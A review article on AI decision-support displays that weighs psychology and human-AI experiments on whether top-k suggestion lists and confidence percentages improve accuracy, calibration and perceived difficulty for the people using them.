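# Do several AI suggestions improve human decisions, or only raise confidence?

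## The question, the measures and what psychology predicts

An AI decision-support system is software that proposes an answer to a question and leaves the final decision to a person. Physicians use such systems to diagnose patients, police analysts use them to search a database for a face, and programmers use them to draft code that someone must approve. The system usually scores many possible answers before displaying any, so its designers must decide how many to show.

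Take a volunteer who sorts photographs from a wildlife camera. One photograph shows a grey-brown animal at dusk, half hidden by a bush. The same AI system, with the same scores, could present its output in any of these ways:

- a single suggestion: coyote;
- a ranked list: coyote, grey wolf, red fox;
- a list with percentages: coyote 62%, grey wolf 30%, red fox 5%.

A volunteer who sees only "coyote" cannot tell that wolf was also a strong possibility. The ranked list includes wolf, but makes fox look just as plausible. The percentages, if reliable, show the volunteer that wolf is more likely than fox.

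Seeing three options could improve the volunteer's decisions, as seems natural to expect when people have more information. The volunteer could also choose the same animal as before and feel surer about it, or the extra options could make the task feel harder without changing the answers. A display can produce one of these effects without the others.

### What the experiments measure

Accuracy is the share of people's final decisions that are correct. The AI system's own top answer may be right more or less often. Confidence is a person's stated probability that their own answer is right. The calibration gap is average confidence minus accuracy. For example, a volunteer who reports 85% confidence on average and labels 70% of the photographs correctly has a gap of 15 points. A positive gap is overconfidence and a negative one is underconfidence. Perceived difficulty is how hard people say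 the task was, and it can change even when accuracy does not.

A top-k list contains the k answers that an AI system scores highest, with k the same for every case, so the volunteer's ranked list is a top-3 list. Coverage is the share of cases in which the displayed list contains the correct answer. Reliance means following the AI's advice, and overreliance means following it when it is wrong. "Following" is harder to define for a list than for a single suggestion, because a person who picks the third entry has followed the list but rejected its top-ranked answer.

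A calibration gap of zero means only that average confidence equals accuracy. Suppose two volunteers each label 100 photographs and get 70 right. The first reports 70% confidence every time, so the gap is zero, but those reports don't help anyone find the 30 wrong labels. The second reports 90% confidence for 60 photographs and gets 54 right, and reports 40% for the other 40 and gets 16 right. Average confidence is again 70%, so the gap is also zero. However, a supervisor with time to recheck 40 labels could choose the second volunteer's low-confidence ones and catch 24 of the 30 mistakes, compared with about 12 if the labels were chosen at random.

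Psychologists use the word resolution for this ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Resolution is arguably more useful than a small gap for someone deciding which AI outputs to check more closely.

The gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people market reports on 12 stocks and asked whether each stock would rise or fall. People were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, but their average confidence was 65%. After several such studies, they concluded that overconfidence is greatest when accuracy is near chance and shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. So if a list of AI suggestions makes a task easier, the gap may close only because accuracy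 rose while confidence stayed the same. That would be a good result, but it would not mean that the list had made people more cautious.

### When a longer list raises accuracy

A longer list can put the right answer in front of people more often, but they still have to pick it. A simple identity separates these two steps:

accuracy = coverage × (chance of picking the right answer when it is on the list) + (1 − coverage) × (chance of finding the right answer unaided when it is not)

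This holds for any display, because the right answer is always either on the list or not. A single suggestion counts as a list with one entry.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI's single suggestion is right 80% of the time and people always accept it. Coverage is 80%, and people always pick the right answer when it is offered and never find it when it is missing, so accuracy is 80%. Now suppose that a list of three suggestions has 95% coverage, and that people still never find an answer that is not on it. Accuracy is then 0.95 times the chance of picking the right answer when it is on the list. To beat 80%, that chance has to exceed 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 84%. If it is only 75%, accuracy is 71%, and people would do better to always accept the single suggestion, even though the list contains the right answer more often.

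Out of 100 cases, the first entry on the list is right in 80, the second or third is right in 15, and the right answer is missing in 5. If the first entry is the same answer the system would have given as its single suggestion, someone who always takes it is right in 80 of the 95 cases the list covers, which is the 84% threshold. The list therefore improves decisions only if people gain by departing from the first entry. Someone who correctly switches in 10 of the 15 cases but wrongly switches in 10 of the 80 gains nothing. People have more than five times as many chances to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

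People do not accept every suggestion, and this can raise the accuracy that a list has to match. If people who see one suggestion keep 76 of the 80 right ones and work out the answer themselves in 6 of the other 20 cases, their accuracy is 82%. If a list includes the right answer in 95% of cases and its readers never find a missing answer, they would need to pick the right answer about 86% of the time when it is listed to match that accuracy. Finding missing answers could add at most five percentage points to the list readers' accuracy.

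This arithmetic leaves out confidence and effort. The best starting point for those is a set of psychology experiments, most of them much older than current AI systems, on what happens when people consider more than one possibility.

### Considering alternatives lowers overconfidence

According to *Known Unknowns* (2015), much of the research on overconfidence attributes it to people's tendency to seek or overweight evidence for a favoured hypothesis over evidence for its alternatives. If that is right, anything that makes people think about the alternatives should reduce overconfidence.

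Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested this using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They recruited 73 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and analysed the answers of 68. Each person first answered ten questions, stating a probability between 50% and 100% that each answer was right. For ten more questions, they had to write down every reason they could find for and against both answers and rate the strength of each reason before choosing.

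Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, so the calibration gap shrank from 9.1 points to 2.8. The drop in confidence and the smaller gap were statistically significant, but the improvements in accuracy and in resolution (how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones) were not. This is good evidence that writing out reasons made people less overconfident, but weaker evidence that it improved their accuracy or resolution.

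A follow-up experiment with 200 people tested which kind of reason narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. People chose an answer first and then wrote one or two short reasons. Writing a reason for their own answer barely changed the gap (from 9.8 points to 9.4), presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing a reason against it reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 5.2. That drop could have been chance, but a finer measure, which compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, improved significantly. People also found it unnatural to argue against their own answer. Of the 66 who had to do so, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in its favour.

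The technique does not always work. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) studied how lawyers predict the results of their own cases. Some of the lawyers had to come up with reasons why they might not achieve their goals, but this did not improve their calibration.

An AI list gives people other candidates rather than making them argue against themselves, so it is closer to what Hirt and Markman (1995) studied in *Multiple Explanation*. In the early summer of 1993, they gave 115 baseball followers information about the seven teams in one major-league division. Explaining how the Montreal Expos might finish first made that outcome seem much more likely. People who had to explain it before making predictions put the chance at 69%, compared with 46% among those who went straight to the predictions.

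Other participants explained an Expos win and then a win by a second team. When the second team was a reasonable contender, the estimate for the Expos fell back to 45% with the St. Louis Cardinals and 51% with the Chicago Cubs. When it was the Florida Marlins, a new team that hardly anyone expected to do well, the estimate stayed at 64%, and people were about as confident in their predictions for the Expos as those who had explained only an Expos win. Explaining a win by a plausible rival also seems to have made people think more widely. Those who had done so for the Cardinals or the Cubs ranked the Philadelphia Phillies, who went on to win, higher in their predictions, although nobody had asked them about that team.

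This suggests that a single answer from an AI may work like the instruction to explain an Expos win. People told "coyote" look at the photograph, see what is coyote-like about it, and become too sure. Adding "wolf" should undo some of this overconfidence, but adding an animal that nobody could mistake for a coyote should not.

The effect may be smaller with AI suggestions than in the laboratory, because participants in these experiments had to write explanations, while a user can glance at a list and move on. Hirt and Markman also cite a 1994 study by the psychologist Derek Koehler, in which people who generated their own hypotheses considered more alternatives and were less overconfident than people who evaluated hypotheses supplied by someone else, as users of an AI list do.

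Confidence in an AI's suggestion is also different from confidence in one's own decision. In an earlier experiment by Hirt and Markman, 307 students judged whether a taste for risk makes someone a better or worse fire fighter. Those who had explained two different possibilities gave less slanted estimates than those who had explained one, but were just as confident in them. A second suggestion could likewise weaken people's confidence in the AI's top suggestion without making them less sure of their own final choice.

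### Implausible alternatives can raise confidence

A top-k list must contain k entries even when only one makes sense. For a sharp photograph of a zebra, a top-3 list might read "zebra, horse, park bench". Intuitively, people would ignore "park bench" or, at worst, become slightly less sure that the photograph shows a zebra.

Support theory, a standard account in psychology, suggests the same. It treats the judged probability of an answer as the strength of the evidence for it, called its support, divided by the total support for that answer and its rivals. If one answer has a support of 6 and its only rival has a support of 4, the judged probability of the first is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. If people simply added in two very weak rivals with a support of 0.5 each, that probability would fall to 6 ÷ 11, or about 55%.

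Windschitl and Chambers (2004), in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, found the opposite. They asked 44 students about the results of fictional surveys, such as how likely it was that pizza was the favourite dinner of American children. Some students saw hamburger as the only other option. Others also saw eggplant parmesan and grilled fish, which the researchers called duds. Across ten such questions, students rated the likelihood of the answer they were asked about at 9.37 on an 11-point scale with the duds and 8.55 without them. The duds also raised the ratings of the other plausible answer, such as hamburger, even though both answers cannot become likelier if only one can win.

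Windschitl and Chambers offer two explanations and suspect that both play a part. People may compare the favourite with each rival in turn, and each easy win makes it look stronger. Or they may weigh the favourite against the average rival, and duds bring that average down. In the numerical example, this would lower the rivals' average strength from 4 to about 1.7 and raise the judged probability to 78%. A further experiment supports the comparison explanation in particular. In it, 38 students rated how much children like pizza compared with all dinner foods, and did the same for the other survey questions. Their ratings were still higher if duds had appeared in the question (7.62 against 7.20 out of 9).

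The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers ask about confidence. In another experiment, 111 students saw the same survey questions. Those who could place an imaginary bet of up to $5 staked $3.77 with the duds and $3.36 without. Those who had to give a percentage said 68.6% and 67.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that asking for a percentage reminds people of the rules of probability, including the rule that extra options cannot make the others more likely. Time pressure made the effect larger. Windschitl and Krizan (2005), in *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases*, found something similar with imaginary raffles. People relied more on quick comparisons between ticket holders when they were short of time or when the scale had no numbers.

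Padding an AI list should make people surer of the entry they already favoured. The effect should be strongest among users who are in a hurry and express their confidence by acting on it, as in much real work. It should be weakest in experiments that ask for confidence as a percentage, as much confidence research does, and such experiments could miss it altogether. One way to avoid padding is to let the list's length vary from case to case, as in conformal prediction, which sets the length so that coverage reaches a chosen level on average.

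The duds in the survey experiments gave students no information about whether the favourite was correct, but a dud in an AI list might. An AI system may rank a park bench third because there was no serious rival to the zebra, in which case some extra confidence in the zebra is justified. It may also do so because it handles an unfamiliar photograph badly. A rise in confidence is a problem only if accuracy does not rise with it, so researchers need to measure both.

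### More options can make choosing harder

The last prediction, about effort, comes from the choice overload hypothesis, according to which people with too many options become less willing to choose, or less happy with what they chose. In the best-known experiment, which the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, shoppers at a grocery store passed a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. More people stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of them bought a jam with the coupon they received, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the smaller one. In a related study, people who chose from 30 chocolates found the choice more enjoyable than people who chose from 6, but also more difficult and frustrating, and they were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked.

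These results have not held up well as a general rule. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger set was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Scheibehenne had also tried to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket and found no overload. But individual results varied widely, with some experiments showing clear harm and others a clear benefit. People who knew the subject well or already had firm preferences tended to do better with more options.

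Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found more support for the choice overload hypothesis, using 99 observations and 7,202 participants. They found that overload is more likely when the decision task is difficult, when the set of options is complex, when people are unsure what they want, and when their main goal is to save effort. Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect was significant. The two analyses are closer than they look, since an average near zero can hide harm in some settings and benefit in others. They disagree about whether anyone can say in advance which settings those are. Scheibehenne and colleagues could not identify sufficient conditions for overload, while Chernev and colleagues believe they found four that reliably promote it.

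Neither analysis applies directly to AI suggestions. The "small" sets in the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues combined had seven options on average and the large ones had 34, so a list of three would count as very short. Choices such as which jam to buy also have no correct answer, and the experiments mostly recorded satisfaction or whether people chose anything at all, so they cannot show whether a longer list leads to more mistakes. They are relevant to how difficult a choice feels, and the prediction there depends on what a list of three is compared with. Three candidates take more work to consider than a single suggestion, especially if they look alike and the user is in a hurry. But a volunteer with no AI help has to consider every animal that might live in the area, and a list of three would narrow that choice.

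## Five ranked labels against one: an image recognition experiment

*Communicating Uncertain Information from Deep Learning Models in Human Machine Teams* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that made both comparisons. Some people identified photographs with no AI help, some saw one AI suggestion, and others saw a list of five. The researchers measured accuracy, confidence and perceived difficulty in each group.

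They recruited 286 English-speaking adults through Prolific, an online pool of research participants, and randomly assigned each person to one of six displays. This gave 45 to 49 people per group. The displays were:

- no suggestion;
- the AI's top label;
- the top label with a bar showing the AI's confidence in it, from 0% to 100%;
- the AI's top five labels in alphabetical order;
- the top five labels, ranked from most to least likely;
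- the same ranked list with a confidence bar for each label.

Each person saw 24 photographs and typed an answer to the question "What is this a picture of?" for each one. The instructions asked them to be specific. People could type anything, so those who saw a list were free to ignore it. After each photograph, they rated their confidence in their answer on a six-point scale from 0% to 100%. They rated the task's difficulty once, at the end, on a five-point scale.

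The labels came from a 2012 image classifier trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017, a reprint of their original paper), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report that the classifier's first guess was wrong for 37.5% of test images and that all five of its top guesses were wrong for 17.0%. Showing five labels instead of one would therefore raise the share of those images shown with a correct label from 62.5% to 83%.

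Coverage in the experiment may have been different. The researchers chose their 24 photographs from 88 published with the classifier, looking for photographs where the labelled object was clearly a focus and for a mix of right and wrong suggestions. They do not report how often the list included the right label. However, *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) used 32 plant and animal photographs from the same 88. The top label was right for 19 of them, and the top five included the right label for 27.

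### Four definitions of a correct answer

Because people typed their answers freely, someone had to decide which ones were correct. The researchers sorted the answers by hand using four definitions. For a photograph labelled "nail", they worked like this:

- **Exact match:** the answer is the ImageNet label, "nail".
- **Synonym:** the answer is another name for the same thing, such as "metal nails".
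- **Present:** the answer names something else in the photograph, such as "white wall".
- **Category:** the answer names a broader class, such as "hardware".

Each definition also accepts everything the earlier ones accept. The table shows the results for the two strictest definitions, along with confidence and difficulty. The researchers take a higher difficulty score to mean a harder task.

| Display | Exact match | Synonym | Confidence | Difficulty |
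|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 25% | 38% | 63% | 3.8 |
| One label | 46% | 56% | 71% | 3.3 |
| One label with bar | 49% | 58% | 66% | 3.2 |
| Five labels, alphabetical | 47% | 58% | 67% | 4.3 (probably a misprint for 3.3) |
| Five labels, ranked | 49% | 60% | 73% | 2.7 |
| Five labels, ranked, with bars | 50% | 61% | 73% | 2.9 |

AI suggestions helped people give more specific answers. Someone who would have typed "dog" might type the breed after seeing a suggestion. Under the exact-match, synonym and present definitions, every group that saw suggestions was significantly more accurate than the group that saw none. But under the category definition, people with no AI help were right 75% of the time, compared with 74% to 79% in the other groups, and none of those differences was significant. So people could usually tell roughly what they were looking at without the AI.

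Some of the improvement in exact matches probably came from wording alone, because people who saw the AI's labels could copy ImageNet's vocabulary, while people without them had to guess it. Tests of AI models have a similar problem. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked models to name images using a list of 1,000 categories, and the models sometimes gave a name that was not on the list. Matching such answers to the closest category, instead of marking them wrong, raised the measured accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, from 43% to 53%. The synonym definition is therefore a fairer test of object recognition than exact match.

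The synonym definition still depends on ImageNet having the right label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images, which researchers use to test classifiers. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images had more than one valid label. These problems were probably rarer among the 24 photographs in the experiment, since the experimenters picked ones with a prominent labelled object. But a person who correctly named a different object would still have been marked wrong.

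### Did five labels beat one?

Subramanian and colleagues analysed this in two ways, with results that seem to conflict. They first used Tukey tests to compare every pair of the six groups. With 15 pairs, a few differences are likely to look meaningful by chance, so the test requires a larger difference before it counts as significant. No two groups that saw AI suggestions differed significantly in accuracy.

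For the second analysis, the researchers left out the group with no suggestions and the group with the alphabetical list. They combined the two groups that saw one label (98 people) and compared them with the two combined groups that saw a ranked list (97 people). This time people who saw five labels did better, with synonym accuracy of 61% against 57%. The advantage was similar under the other definitions: 50% against 47% for exact match, 68% against 64% for present and 79% against 75% for category. Because they were running so many tests, the researchers had decided to rely only on results with a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the displays were equally good. All the results except exact match met that threshold.

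The two analyses can both be right. The published test statistics suggest that the first could reliably detect differences in synonym accuracy of roughly 6 points, while the second could detect differences of about 3 points because it compared two large groups instead of many small ones. A true difference of 4 points would be detected in the second analysis but not in the first. "No significant difference" in the first analysis therefore doesn't mean that the displays worked equally well.

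The second analysis adjusts for people's confidence and for how difficult they found the task. The display could have changed both, so adjusting for them can distort the display's estimated effect. Any distortion is probably small, because the unadjusted averages in the table show almost the same gap.

The four-point gain is small, amounting to about one more correct answer per person over 24 photographs. It also looks small next to the increase in coverage from showing more labels. In the 2023 experiment, going from one label to five raised coverage by 25 percentage points across 32 photographs. If the 24 photographs were similar, people turned only about a sixth of the extra coverage into greater accuracy. The rest would not have improved accuracy because people did not pick the right label when it appeared lower down, abandoned a correct top label, or would have known the answer anyway.

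People who saw the same five labels in alphabetical order had a synonym accuracy of 58%, about the same as people who saw one label. Including them with the other two groups that saw five labels would have lowered the five-label average to about 60%. The second analysis is therefore evidence only for a ranked list of five labels. It is weak evidence that the ranking itself matters, because the first analysis found no significant difference between the alphabetical and ranked lists.

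Still, the alphabetical group did rather well, given that they could not see which label the AI preferred. Choosing at random from the five labels would have given them the right one less than 20% of the time, so they must have recognised many of the right labels themselves.

People would have less room to improve on a current classifier's top label. The best of the 13 models that Kisel and colleagues tested gave the correct top label for about 90% of images across 625 ImageNet categories. Four more labels could therefore raise the share of images with the correct label on the list by 10 points at most, compared with about 20 for the 2012 classifier. People would also have more chances to abandon a correct top label by mistake. For everyday photographs like these, a list of five would probably help less now than it did in 2020, although harder tasks could still leave it plenty of room to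 help.

### Ranked and alphabetical lists

The two plain lists of five contained the same labels, so any difference in results should come from the order of the labels and from what people learned about how the AI ranked them. Accuracy was nearly the same. Under the synonym definition it was 60% for the ranked list and 58% for the alphabetical one, and under exact match it was 49% and 47%. Confidence was 73% for the ranked list and 67% for the alphabetical one, and the published difficulty scores were 2.7 and 4.3.

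The averages overstate the evidence that ranking made people feel better about the task without much improving their performance. The researchers report that people who saw one plain label, and people who saw either ranked list, were each significantly more confident than people with no suggestions. But they report no significant difference in confidence between the ranked and alphabetical lists. Going by the spread of the published scores, the Tukey test would have needed a difference of about 8 points, and the observed difference was 6. A test of just these two groups would have been more sensitive, and planning one would have been reasonable, since one of the study's questions was whether several suggestions need ranking.

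The difference in difficulty was significant, but the figure of 4.3 is almost certainly wrong. If it were right, the average difficulty score for all 286 people would be above 3.3, but the table gives 3.2. The statistic from the overall test for differences between the groups would be more than twice as large as the one reported. The alphabetical list would also be significantly harder than a single label, and the researchers report no such difference. A score of 3.3 would fit all of these results. *Communicating uncertain information from deep learning models to users* (Subramanian, 2021), a thesis that reprints the experiment, also gives 4.3.

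If the likely correction is right, ranking lowered the difficulty score by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, rather than 1.6. The paper's conclusion that the alphabetical list felt harder than any other display would then be wrong, because people with no suggestions gave a higher average of 3.8. The alphabetical list seems to have felt about as hard as a single suggestion.

A more serious problem is that the scores may run in the opposite direction. The paper describes the scale as going from "extremely difficult" to "extremely easy" but does not explain how the researchers numbered the answers. If they numbered them in that order, a higher score would mean an easier task, and participants would have found the ranked list harder than the alphabetical one.

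One result gives some reason to suspect this. Across all participants, more confident people had higher difficulty scores (a correlation of 0.26), and it would be strange if the people surest of their answers found the task hardest. In the second experiment in Subramanian's thesis, where a higher score definitely meant a harder task, difficulty correlated negatively with confidence both before people saw the AI's ranking (−0.21) and afterwards (−0.16). The researchers may have made a mistake only in reporting the first experiment's correlation. But until someone checks the original data, it is uncertain whether ranking makes a list feel easier or harder.

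The time people took is a rough alternative measure of effort. They spent 27 seconds per photograph with the alphabetical list and 23 with the plain ranked list, compared with 23 for one plain label and 21 for no suggestions. The shorter time with the ranked list fits the idea that ranking saves some effort, but individual times varied a great deal and the researchers report no test of these differences. Later work has not settled whether ranking saves effort. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) measured the workload of 104 people who chose among eight suggested replies to customer emails, but all of their lists were ranked.

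### Were people too confident?

Subramanian and colleagues do not report calibration gaps. The ones below, in percentage points, are new calculations from the rounded averages in the paper.

| Display | Exact match | Synonym | Present | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 38 | 25 | 15 | −12 |
| One label | 25 | 15 | 7 | −6 |
| One label with bar | 17 | 8 | 1 | −8 |
| Five labels, alphabetical | 20 | 9 | 1 | −9 |
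| Five labels, ranked | 24 | 13 | 5 | −5 |
| Five labels, ranked, with bars | 23 | 12 | 4 | −6 |

Under the synonym definition, people with no AI help were the most overconfident, with average confidence 25 points above their accuracy. The gap was smaller in all five groups that saw suggestions, because accuracy rose by 18 to 23 points while average confidence rose by only 3 to 10. This resembles the older studies in which overconfidence faded as questions became easier.

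Five ranked labels made people more overconfident than a single label only when the labels came with bars. Without bars, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 15 points for one label and 13 for five, because accuracy rose more than confidence. With bars, the gap was 8 points for one label and 12 for five, because confidence rose by 7 points and accuracy by only 3. The results differ mostly because people shown one label were less confident with a bar (66%) than without one (71%), while people shown five were equally confident either way. The researchers suggest that bars help people choose among several labels, but that a bar on a single label only creates doubt because there is nothing to compare it with. The bars were hard to read, since they were all one colour and the label text overlapped them.

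The gap was 9 points with the alphabetical list and 13 with the plain ranked one. This result comes closest to showing confidence rising without a matching rise in accuracy. But the researchers did not test whether the gaps differed, and a 4-point difference between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows which definition of "correct" people had in mind. Under the category definition, every gap turns negative, and the people with no suggestions go from the most overconfident group to the most underconfident. Someone who types "dog" for a photograph of a husky and reports 95% confidence is badly overconfident if the right answer is "husky", but well calibrated if "dog" counts as correct. People were told to be specific, which favours a narrow definition, but they were asked only how confident they were in their answer.

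The suggestions may also have changed what people were confident about. A person with no AI help might be 80% sure of "dog", while a person who has seen the AI's label might be 80% sure of "husky", which is a more specific claim. Comparing the groups' average confidence cannot show this change.

Even the size of the gaps is uncertain, because the researchers do not explain how they converted the six points on the confidence scale into percentages. In the 2023 experiment, they counted each answer as the lowest value in its range, so "80–99%" became 80%. If they did the same in 2020, people were more confident than the table suggests. That would increase the overconfidence and could reduce or eliminate the underconfidence found with the category definition.

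The experiment provides little evidence on resolution. Measuring it would require comparing each person's confidence on the photographs they got right with their confidence on those they got wrong, but the researchers compared confidence and accuracy between people. More confident people were slightly more accurate under some of the definitions in the analysis of all six groups, but this link disappeared in the analysis of the four groups that saw one label or a ranked list.

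They also did not analyze photographs for which the AI's top label was right separately from those for which it was wrong. A ranked list could make people more confident in both correct and incorrect labels, and the average would not show how much of the added confidence was justified. Nor did they separate lists of five plausible labels from lists padded with implausible ones, although the dud-alternative effect suggests that implausible labels could raise confidence in the top one. They left the effect of incorrect suggestions to future research.

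## Showing how confident the AI is in each option

A ranked list shows the order of the AI's answers but not how much its confidence in them differs. Percentages or shading can add this information. In principle, people could then accept the first answer when the AI is confident and look harder at the alternatives when it is not.

### One highlighted answer or sixteen shaded ones

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, tested this with 135 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person sorted 192 photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, boat and chair. The researchers had distorted most of the photographs, some of them heavily. For each photograph, people chose a category on their own, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the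 correct category.

The advice appeared on a grid of the 16 categories. For 66 people, the grid shaded every category according to the AI's confidence in it, from white to dark green. For the other 69, it highlighted only the AI's top answer, always in the same green. Each person worked with one of three classifiers, which made six groups of 20 to 24 people. Classifier A was less accurate than people working alone, B was about as accurate, and C was more accurate.

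On average, people improved on their first answers after seeing the advice, whichever classifier and display they had. The table compares the results for the shaded grid with those for a single highlighted answer.

| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of switching from the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| A (worse than people) | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| B (about the same) | no significant difference | 41% higher |
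| C (better than people) | 14% higher | 30% lower |

The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the changes in accuracy are smaller than these figures may suggest. If people who saw one highlighted answer were right 70% of the time, a 23% drop in the odds would lower that to 64%, and a 14% rise would raise it to 73%.

With the weakest classifier, shading led people to change their minds more often and made them less accurate. With the strongest classifier, shading led them to change their minds less often and slightly improved their accuracy. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who see no confidence information rely on their general impression of the AI. If the AI is usually right, they may defer to it even when they are sure of their own answer and the AI is close to guessing. Shading lets them notice those cases.

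The researchers attribute classifier A's result to misleading shading. Of the three classifiers, A had the largest mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, probably because it had no extra training on distorted photographs. But it was also the least accurate, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effects of poor accuracy and misleading confidence.

The benefit with classifier C is less certain than its p-value (below 0.02) suggests. The analysis adjusts for how distorted each photograph was but apparently not for differences between people. It compares 20 people who saw shading with 21 who did not, so a few unusually good observers in one group could produce a difference of two or three points. The harm with classifier A is larger and so less likely to be due to chance, though the same problem applies.

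### The same list with and without percentages

Unlike the single answer, the shaded grid showed people other candidates and the AI's confidence in them. The 2023 experiment by Subramanian and colleagues isolated the effect of showing this confidence by giving everyone the same candidates.

For each of 32 plant and animal photographs, 201 people chose from six labels. The AI supplied five, and the researchers added the sixth, which was the right label whenever the AI had missed it. People chose first with the labels in random order, then again with the labels in the AI's order. For 102 of them, the second list also showed the AI's probability for each label, both as a number and as a bar coloured from green to red. This display was easier to read than the one-colour bars in the 2020 study.

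Participants' accuracy rose from 36% before they saw the AI's ranking to 54% after, and their confidence rose from 43% to 57%. People who saw probabilities were more accurate than those who saw only the ranking (57% against 52%), but not significantly more confident (58% against 56%). Their calibration gap was therefore 1 point, compared with 5 for the ranking-only group. Both gaps are probably too small because of how the researchers converted the confidence ratings, but this should have affected the two groups about equally. Perceived difficulty was almost the same in both groups, at 3.1 and 3.2 on a five-point scale.

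It is less clear that the probabilities helped people spot the AI's mistakes. Someone who always took the first label would have been right 59% of the time, and neither group's average reached that. Individual scores also varied less among people who saw probabilities, with a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 9. Both results are consistent with the probabilities mainly persuading more people to take the first label. The improvement was clearest for plants, which people knew little about (53% against 46%), and was smaller and not significant for animals.

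*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from adding probabilities for every option. The study used two kinds of puzzle, with 20 people in each group, and questions were picked so that the AI was right on six out of ten. On visual pattern puzzles, people who saw probabilities were the most accurate, at 60.5%, but no form of AI help did significantly better than the AI's answer alone. On logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), accuracy was 47% with probabilities and 48.5% without.

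The LSAT results show how a display can help people catch errors without making them more accurate overall. When people saw probabilities, they corrected 35% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answer. But they also accepted fewer of its right answers (55% against 62.5%). Because the AI was right more often than wrong, the extra right answers they rejected slightly outnumbered the extra errors they corrected. With groups this small, neither difference is reliable on its own.

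### Calibrated percentages and percentages that only look precise

An AI's percentages are calibrated if they match how often its suggestions are correct. For example, about 70% of the animals it labels "coyote, 70%" should be coyotes. A system that displays 97.3% for answers that are right 70% of the time is badly overconfident, however precise the number looks.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) show how to calibrate an AI's scores in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether each of about 42,000 statements based on Wikipedia was true, and used the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false" as a raw score. They then sorted the statements into 200 groups by score and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. If 80% of the statements in a group were true, the display would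 show 80% for each of them. Because there are only two possible answers, this percentage gives the AI's confidence in both.

People did about as well with rough percentages as with exact ones. In one condition, they saw only three possible values (24%, 57% or 81%), each the average for a wide band of statements. They classified 72.5% of statements correctly, compared with 72.3% when they saw the exact percentages. The three values were still calibrated, so they were less detailed but not misleading.

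The percentages in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) looked just as exact but were much less informative. The researchers showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and two source documents that people could open. They chose the claims so that high and low certainty each came with both right and wrong verdicts, so higher certainty was no reason to expect a correct verdict.

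The researchers derived the percentage from how evenly the AI spread its probability over three labels (true, false and not enough information), so it wasn't the probability that the verdict was right either. For a claim about windmills, the display read "False" with 31% certainty. That can't have been the probability of the most likely label, because the largest of three probabilities that add up to 100% must be at least 33%. Someone who read 31% as the chance that the claim was false would have concluded that it was probably true, even though the source documents contradicted the claim.

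Calibration also depends on the cases. Percentages that are accurate for ordinary photographs can be far off for unusual ones. This matters for a later experiment with unfamiliar images, which showed scores beside ten labels. Calibration can also fail when researchers deliberately pick questions the AI gets wrong, as Cohen and colleagues did.

Even good calibration may not be enough, because people combine the AI's percentage with their own judgement. In an online card game, people looked at cards from a pile, guessed whether the next card drawn would be red or black and said how confident they were. They then saw an AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The AI's guesses alone would have been equally accurate in every group, but its percentages fitted people's own confidence better in some groups than in others. A good fit meant that red was more likely whenever both the person's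 confidence in red and the AI's percentage were higher. People made better final guesses when the fit was good. In the group with the worst fit, the AI's percentages were off by 3.6 points on average, which was less than the 5.5 and 9.0 points in two groups with a better fit.

### How the AI's confidence affects people's own

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, high AI certainty made people more confident in their own decisions, even though it was unrelated to whether the AI's verdict was right. For each claim, people chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They used the verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. Their average confidence was about 5.9 out of 7 with high certainty and 5.6 with low certainty. This difference is small but statistically significant. However, each combination of certainty and correctness seems to have included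 only two claims, so the choice of claims could explain part of the difference.

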